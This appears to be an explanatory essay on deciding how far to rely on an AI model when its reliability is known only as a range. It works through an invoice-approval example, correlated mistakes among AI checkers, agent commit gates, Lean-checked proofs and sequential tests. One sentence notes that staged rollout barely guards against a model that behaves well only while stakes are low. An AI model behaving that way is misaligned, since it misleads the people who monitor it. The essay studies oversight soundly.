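Critics in online discussions reply that the ends of an interval are as arbitrary as a point. If the company can't justify 0.945, it may not be able to justify 0.90 to 0.99 over 0.89 to 0.98 either. It could use a set of possible intervals, but that set would need limits too, and so on without end. Jon Williamson argues that people should stop at a single probability. The encyclopedia's answer is that people should make their model of belief only as complicated as the problem requires, just as someone predicting the tides has to include the moon's gravity but can leave out Venus's.

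The force of the objection depends on the decision rule. Under maximality, intervals of 0.90 to 0.99, 0.89 to 0.98 and 0.92 to 0.97 all leave the company undecided, so it does not have to defend the exact ends. Under the worst-case rule, the company relies on the model only if the lower end is at least 0.95. If it can't justify choosing between 0.94 and 0.96 for a single probability, it may find it just as hard to choose between them for the lower end. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the worst-case rule, which is also the rule that handles Elga's bets best.

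Another complaint is that maximality uses only the two ends of the range, even if the company thinks values near the middle are more credible. The company could give each value a weight, but if it then averages them, it has a single probability again. For example, weights of one quarter on 0.90, one half on 0.96 and one quarter on 0.99 give an average of 0.9525, at which relying on the model would gain 50 cents an invoice. Hill's nested sets keep some of the information about which values are more credible without requiring exact weights, though someone must still choose the ends of each set.

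### Unstable guesses and indeterminate beliefs

A middle view is that people do have a best guess, and an interval shows how far that guess might move with more thought or evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Miriam Schoenfield takes a partly similar view, arguing that evidence always supports an exact probability but that people with limited powers of reasoning need not have one.

On the middle view, someone who has to choose now should act on the best guess. The interval helps someone who can wait decide whether to investigate first. Suppose the company has a year of past invoices it could run through the model. The company thinks this test would show a reliability of 0.93, 0.96 or 0.99, each equally likely, so its best guess is 0.96.

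| Result of the investigation | Value if the company relies on the model now | Value if it investigates first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | loss of $4 | $0, because it keeps the check |
| 0.96 | gain of $2 | gain of $2 |
| 0.99 | gain of $8 | gain of $8 |
| average | gain of $2 | gain of $3.33 |

The company would rely on the model if it had to choose today. If it could wait, the investigation would be worth up to $1.33 an invoice, or about $13,300 over 10,000 invoices.

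This advice is sensible, but it assumes the company can say how likely each result is. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguishes unstable beliefs, which would change with more thought or evidence, from indeterminate beliefs, which have no exact value and may still have none after long thought.

Exactness and stability are separate properties of a belief. Someone with a flat prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 but raises it to 2/3 after seeing one head, so the belief is exact but very unstable. The company's allowance for differences between tests and real use may be stable but inexact. Its managers might discuss it for months, run every test they can, and still have no reason to narrow it below four percentage points either way.

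For a belief of the second kind, the middle view may offer no number to act on. Its defenders can ask the company to estimate where an ideal investigation would end. But if the company can give only an interval for that too, it still needs one of the rules for intervals. Some defenders of the middle view accept that part of an interval might remain even after unlimited thought.

### Two mistakes about ignorance

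When nobody can give the probability of a danger, people sometimes conclude that there is no danger. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press, and that society should go ahead. He considered extinction a distant possibility, but thought the same of every other future that people imagine.

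Alexander tries to find a sound argument behind this, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One argument is that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a base rate close to 100 per cent, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first comparison. Another argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 outcomes, but listing more harmless outcomes could make any danger look small. The last argument is that people should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

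These replies are convincing against the claim that a danger is unlikely because we know little about it, but Cowen may have meant something else. A commenter on Ngo (2023), *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, reads Cowen as arguing that society has done well by being optimistic about the unknown and letting people act on their own judgement, so it should keep doing so. That argument depends on whether AI resembles past technologies closely enough.

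Alexander would give a probability of 50 per cent to a statement about which people are totally uncertain, such as "bloxors are greeblic". This proposal is also open to question, because it treats a statement and its denial as equally likely. It shares some of the weakness of counting 100 outcomes equally, since the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

An analysis that may be wrong still counts towards the overall estimate. Another commenter on Ngo's post points out that if people's main analysis may be wrong, they have to fall back on what they would have believed without it. Suppose the company's analysts put the chance of bad training at 1 per cent, but their analysis has a 20 per cent chance of being worthless. If the company would otherwise have said 30 per cent, the overall figure is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 per cent. This is below the limit of about 11.4 per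 cent, so the company can still rely on the model. If it would otherwise have said 60 per cent, the figure is 12.8 per cent, which is above the limit.

The opposite mistake is to refuse to rely on any model whose reliability nobody can state exactly. Suppose the company also wants a model to suggest cost codes for its invoices. A right suggestion saves $10 and a wrong one costs $5 to correct, so the reliance threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. If the model's reliability is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.90, the company gains between $4 and $8.50 per suggestion on average, so it should use the model even without a better estimate.

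Even when the interval contains the threshold, refusing to settle on a single number can be expensive. If the invoice model's reliability turned out to be 0.99, a company that kept checking 3,000 invoices a month would give up $24,000 a month.

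## Checking, partial use and other ways to need the number less

A company that cannot narrow its estimate of a model's reliability can look for an option that does well across the whole interval. Simeone treats abstaining, or passing a case to a person, as extra actions in the same decision problem. A cheap second check is another. Suppose one costs $3 an invoice and catches 80 per cent of the model's wrong approvals. Staff handle whatever it stops, so those invoices are worth zero, the same as under the full staff check. If r is the model's reliability and c is the share of wrong approvals that the second check catches, an invoice is worth on average

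10r − 190(1 − r)(1 − c) − 3 dollars.

| Option | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.99 | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| full staff check | $0 | $0 | $8.00 |
| rely on the model unchecked | −$10.00 | $8.00 | $12.20 |
| rely on it with the second check | $2.20 | $6.52 | $1.48 |

The second check does better than the full staff check at every reliability in the interval, so the company can drop the full check without knowing r. Relying on the model unchecked is still better if r is above about 0.98, but by at most $1.48 an invoice. The earlier minimax-regret split between checked and unchecked invoices could fall short by up to $4.44.

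The second check removes most of the mistakes. At a reliability of 0.90, 90 invoices in 100 are right and only two wrong ones get through, so 97.8 per cent of the approvals are right. At 0.99, the figure is 99.8 per cent. The check lowers the reliability above which the company can use a model profitably from 0.95 to about 0.85.

But the company now depends on c, which it may know no better than r. At a reliability of 0.90, the check pays only if it catches at least 68 per cent of wrong approvals. The calculation assumes that the check stops no correct approvals. If it stopped more than 24 per cent of them, the $2.20 would disappear.

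### Mistakes that models share

The obvious second check is another AI model. If it is as reliable as the first, it catches a share r(1 − φ) of the first model's mistakes, where φ is the correlation between the two models' mistakes. This correlation is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same invoices. At a reliability of 0.90, the checking model would catch 90 per cent of the mistakes if they were independent. For it to catch 68 per cent, φ must be below 0.24, or below about 0.20 once the company allows for the correct approvals that the checking model wrongly flags.

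Measured correlations are often higher than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found an average φ of 0.39. With that value, the checking model would catch only 55 per cent of mistakes, and the company would lose about $2.60 an invoice at a reliability of 0.90.

Adding more models does not help much. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones by the formula used earlier for invoices from the same supplier, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but the task used sentences on which people often disagree, so that figure is a poor guide to accuracy on invoices. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same dependence between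 models on another task, where ten judge models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures. More accurate models may therefore not be better at checking one another.

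Majority voting works less well for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but that answer did not always win the vote. Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each of a set of hard science questions. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

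A checker helps more when it is less similar to the model it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models and found that checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves, from their own family, or from models whose solutions resembled theirs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much pairs of models differed in their writing patterns. After correcting for chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs. They still shared more than chance would produce.

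Song (2026) ran the experiment closest to the company's problem in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. This may be only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The study is small, and neither pair reached the 68 per cent the company needs.

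### Checks that use other information

Two models that read the same wrong record will often make the same mistake, however different they are. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the data. AI agents proposed actions, such as changing a database, that went ahead only if two checks approved them. In many cases some of the data were out of date. The last column below is a minimum, because one rejection was enough to stop an action.

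| Second of the two checks | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| same model, same data | 26% | at least 13% |
| different model, same data | 37% | at least 31% |
| same model, separate data | 67% | at least 26% |
| different model, separate data | 77% | at least 63% |

Changing the data source helped far more than changing the model. Only the last pair caught more than 68 per cent, and it stopped so many safe actions that a company with those rates would lose at least $4 an invoice at a reliability of 0.90. The checking models were very small, so larger ones would probably do better. The advantage of separate data disappeared in a test on financial documents, where one of the models rejected every answer.

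The invoice company could have the second check compare each bill with the warehouse's delivery record instead of reading the same scan again. Similarly, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer of software can only compare a program with itself unless it has a separate statement of what the program should do.

An ordinary rule in the payment system can be better than either model. Zheng and colleagues also ran a live test in which the data sometimes changed between the last check and the action. In 36 such cases, the policies that relied only on checking models all made the same 12 unsafe changes. A rule that tested every condition at the moment of the change allowed none in 216 runs of all kinds. The company's system could likewise refuse to pay the same bill twice. If such a rule cost nothing and stopped 53 per cent of wrong approvals, the company could rely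 on the model without losing money even if the model's reliability were 0.90.

### Outputs that anyone can check

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. If a model names two factors of a very large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku. It helped less with factual questions, because checking those takes much the same knowledge as answering them.

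If a check never passes a wrong answer, the user can keep asking until an answer passes. A less reliable model then costs more money but does not lead the user into error. If each attempt and its check together cost $1, a right answer costs 1/r dollars on average, where r is the model's reliability. That is $1.11 at a reliability of 0.90 and $10 at 0.10.

This breaks down if the check is even slightly unreliable and the model is very poor. If the check passes every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the share of passed answers that are right is

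r / (r + (1 − r)f).

When f is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of the answers that pass are correct if the model is right half the time, but only 50 per cent are correct if it is right 1 per cent of the time.

Proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, come close to the ideal. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since 1979 and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the result the year's most important in its field so far. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently built checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). People can therefore accept the theorem without knowing how often Anthropic's model is right about mathematics.

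People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Lean shows that a proof establishes the statement in its formal files, but not that this statement matches the accompanying paper. Reading the definitions and the final statement is usually far less work than following a 70-page argument. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, but a mathematician who built on the written proof would be using steps that Lean had not checked.

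### Outputs that are costly to check

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, which reports Hansen's finding, also describes a result that is much harder to check. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians also complained that AI companies had flooded their field with papers that people can hardly follow. This is one newspaper's account of one discipline, but it shows how checking can become the bottleneck when models produce work faster than experts can read it.

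When checking is expensive, the user again needs to know the model's reliability to decide whether a check is worthwhile. If the reliability were 0.90, a check that caught 80 per cent of wrong approvals would have to cost less than $5.20 an invoice to beat the full staff check. At 0.99, it could cost up to $9.52. If the only check available cost $7, the company could not decide without a better estimate of the reliability.

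### Breakeven analysis and limits on losses

Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when people know the range of possible results but not the probabilities within it. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the low end. The method cannot decide the question when the range spans the breakeven point, as when a technology worth $900 million might do anything from no harm to catastrophic harm.

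The 68 per cent catch rate is a breakeven point of this kind. The company only has to show that the check's catch rate is above it, not estimate the rate closely. If staff planted eight independent errors and the check caught all of them, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was above breakeven, because a check exactly at breakeven would catch all eight just under 5 per cent of the time (0.684⁸). By comparison, showing that the model's own reliability was above 0.95 took 59 invoices without a failure. A check that really caught 80 per cent of errors would find all eight only 17 per cent of the time, so the company should probably plan a longer test that allows some misses. The planted errors would also have to resemble the model's real ones.

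The company can also lower the breakeven point by limiting what a mistake costs. If a wrong approval costs $90 instead of $190, relying on the model breaks even at a reliability of 0.90. So the company could let the model approve only invoices small enough to keep the loss below $90, and leave the rest to staff. Holding each payment for a few days so that staff could cancel it would have a similar effect. Someone could get around the invoice limit by dividing a large false bill into several small ones, so the company would also need a monthly limit for each supplier. And it would have to confirm that the model was at least 90 per cent reliable on these small invoices.

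### When more evidence is worth its cost

Evidence is worth buying only if it could change the choice. Suppose the model's reliability is either 0.99 or 0.90, and let π be the probability that it is 0.99. Compared with the staff check, relying on the model gains the company an average of $8 an invoice if its reliability is 0.99 and loses $10 if it is 0.90. With a perfect test, the company would rely on the model only if its reliability was 0.99, for an expected gain of 8π dollars an invoice. Without the test, it would rely on the model if the expected gain, 8π − 10(1 − π), was above zero, and would otherwise use the staff check. The test is therefore worth the smaller of 8π and 10(1 − π) dollars an invoice.

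| π | Best choice without a test | Average with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | staff check, $0 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 0.56 | either, $0 | $4.44 | $4.44 |
| 0.80 | rely on the model, $4.40 | $6.40 | $2.00 |

The company may not know π either, but a range can be enough to decide whether to buy the test. If π is between 0.20 and 0.80, the test is worth $1.60 to $4.44 an invoice, or $16,000 to $44,400 over 10,000 invoices. The company should buy it if it costs less than $16,000 and not if it costs more than $44,400. If the cost is between those figures, the company is again choosing under ambiguity, though with less at stake.

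When a good model and a bad one differ this much, a real test can be worth almost as much as a perfect one. Suppose the company tried the model on 100 random invoices and relied on it only if it made four mistakes or fewer. A bad model would pass about 2.4 per cent of the time, and a good one would fail about 0.3 per cent of the time. With π at one half, that test is worth $3.87 an invoice, against $4.00 for a perfect one. More of the same testing would be worth almost nothing if the remaining doubt was about how the model behaves outside tests.

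The $3 second check also reduces the value of evidence. If the check catches 80 per cent of mistakes, even a perfect test is never worth more than $1.32 an invoice, because the company already has an option that does reasonably well at both reliabilities.

The cost of gathering evidence includes the cost of waiting for it. Guidance for US regulators in force until 2023 suggested deferring a decision when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein adds that the missing information usually makes it impossible to calculate whether the delay is worthwhile. The invoice company can at least put an upper limit on the cost of waiting, because unnecessary staff checks cost it at most $24,000 a month.

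### Starting small

The company could start now by relying on the model for only some invoices. In the first month, it could let the model approve 300 chosen at random while staff check the rest, and then compare the 300 payments with suppliers' statements. At a reliability of 0.90, the company would lose about $3,000 on average, compared with $30,000 if the model approved all 3,000. If the results were good, it could move to 1,000 invoices and then to all of them.

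The early results also come from real use, so the company does not have to guess how well test results carry over to it. But they apply only to the kind of invoice in the sample. A company that began with its smallest bills to limit losses would have to start counting again when it moved on to large ones. Staged use offers little protection against a model that behaves well only while the stakes are low.

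A model that starts well can later fail in new ways. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that chose which checks to run, aiming to keep unsafe actions to at most 5 per cent of tasks. The rate was 1.9 per cent when the controller had been calibrated on the kinds of fault it faced. When the researchers left one kind of fault out of the calibration and then tested on it, the rate reached 26 per cent. The company therefore has to keep counting mistakes after it expands the model's use.

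### Counting results as they arrive

The earlier bounds assume that the tester fixes the number of invoices beforehand, so they do not hold if the tester counts continuously and can stop whenever the model passes. A model with a reliability of exactly 0.95 has a 4.8 per cent chance of getting 59 invoices right in a row. Suppose a company that sees a mistake in the first 59 carries on, and accepts the model if it has made at most one mistake in 93 or two in 124. The model has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing each test alone, but a 9.3 per cent chance of passing at least one. If the company kept adding such tests without limit, the model would eventually pass.

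Anytime-valid tests allow the company to look after every invoice and stop whenever it likes. One version keeps a score that starts at 1. The company multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, after each correct approval, and by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, after each wrong one. If the model's reliability is 0.95, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1,

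so the score has no tendency to grow. If the reliability is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore start relying on the model as soon as the score reaches 20, and the chance of wrongly accepting a model at or below the threshold is at most 5 per cent, however often it looks.

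This test is somewhat longer. If the model makes no mistakes, the test ends after 97 invoices, when the score reaches 20, instead of after 59. Each mistake adds about 30 invoices. A model with a reliability of 0.99 would typically need about 140 invoices, and one with a reliability of 0.98 about 250, so the 300 invoices of the first month would often be enough. The 0.98 in the formula is the company's guess at the model's reliability, which it must choose in advance. A bad guess does not weaken the guarantee, but it can make the test very slow. If the model's true reliability were 0.96, for example, the score would tend to fall, and a guess closer to 0.96 would work better.

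The guarantee also requires that, if the model is not good enough, each new invoice has at most a 95 per cent chance of being right, whatever the earlier results were. Ten bills in a row from one supplier would violate this, because their results are correlated. Drawing invoices at random from the whole month's pile largely avoids the problem.

The company can use a similar score to detect that a model has become worse. The score is multiplied by 0.90/0.95 after a correct approval and by 2 after a wrong one, and the company brings back the staff check if it reaches 20. If the model's reliability stays at 0.95 or above, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the company keeps the score. Five mistakes among the first 13 invoices would be enough to raise the alarm. After a long run of correct approvals, however, the score is close to zero and it would take many mistakes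 to reach 20, so the company should start a new score every month and accept a separate 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time.
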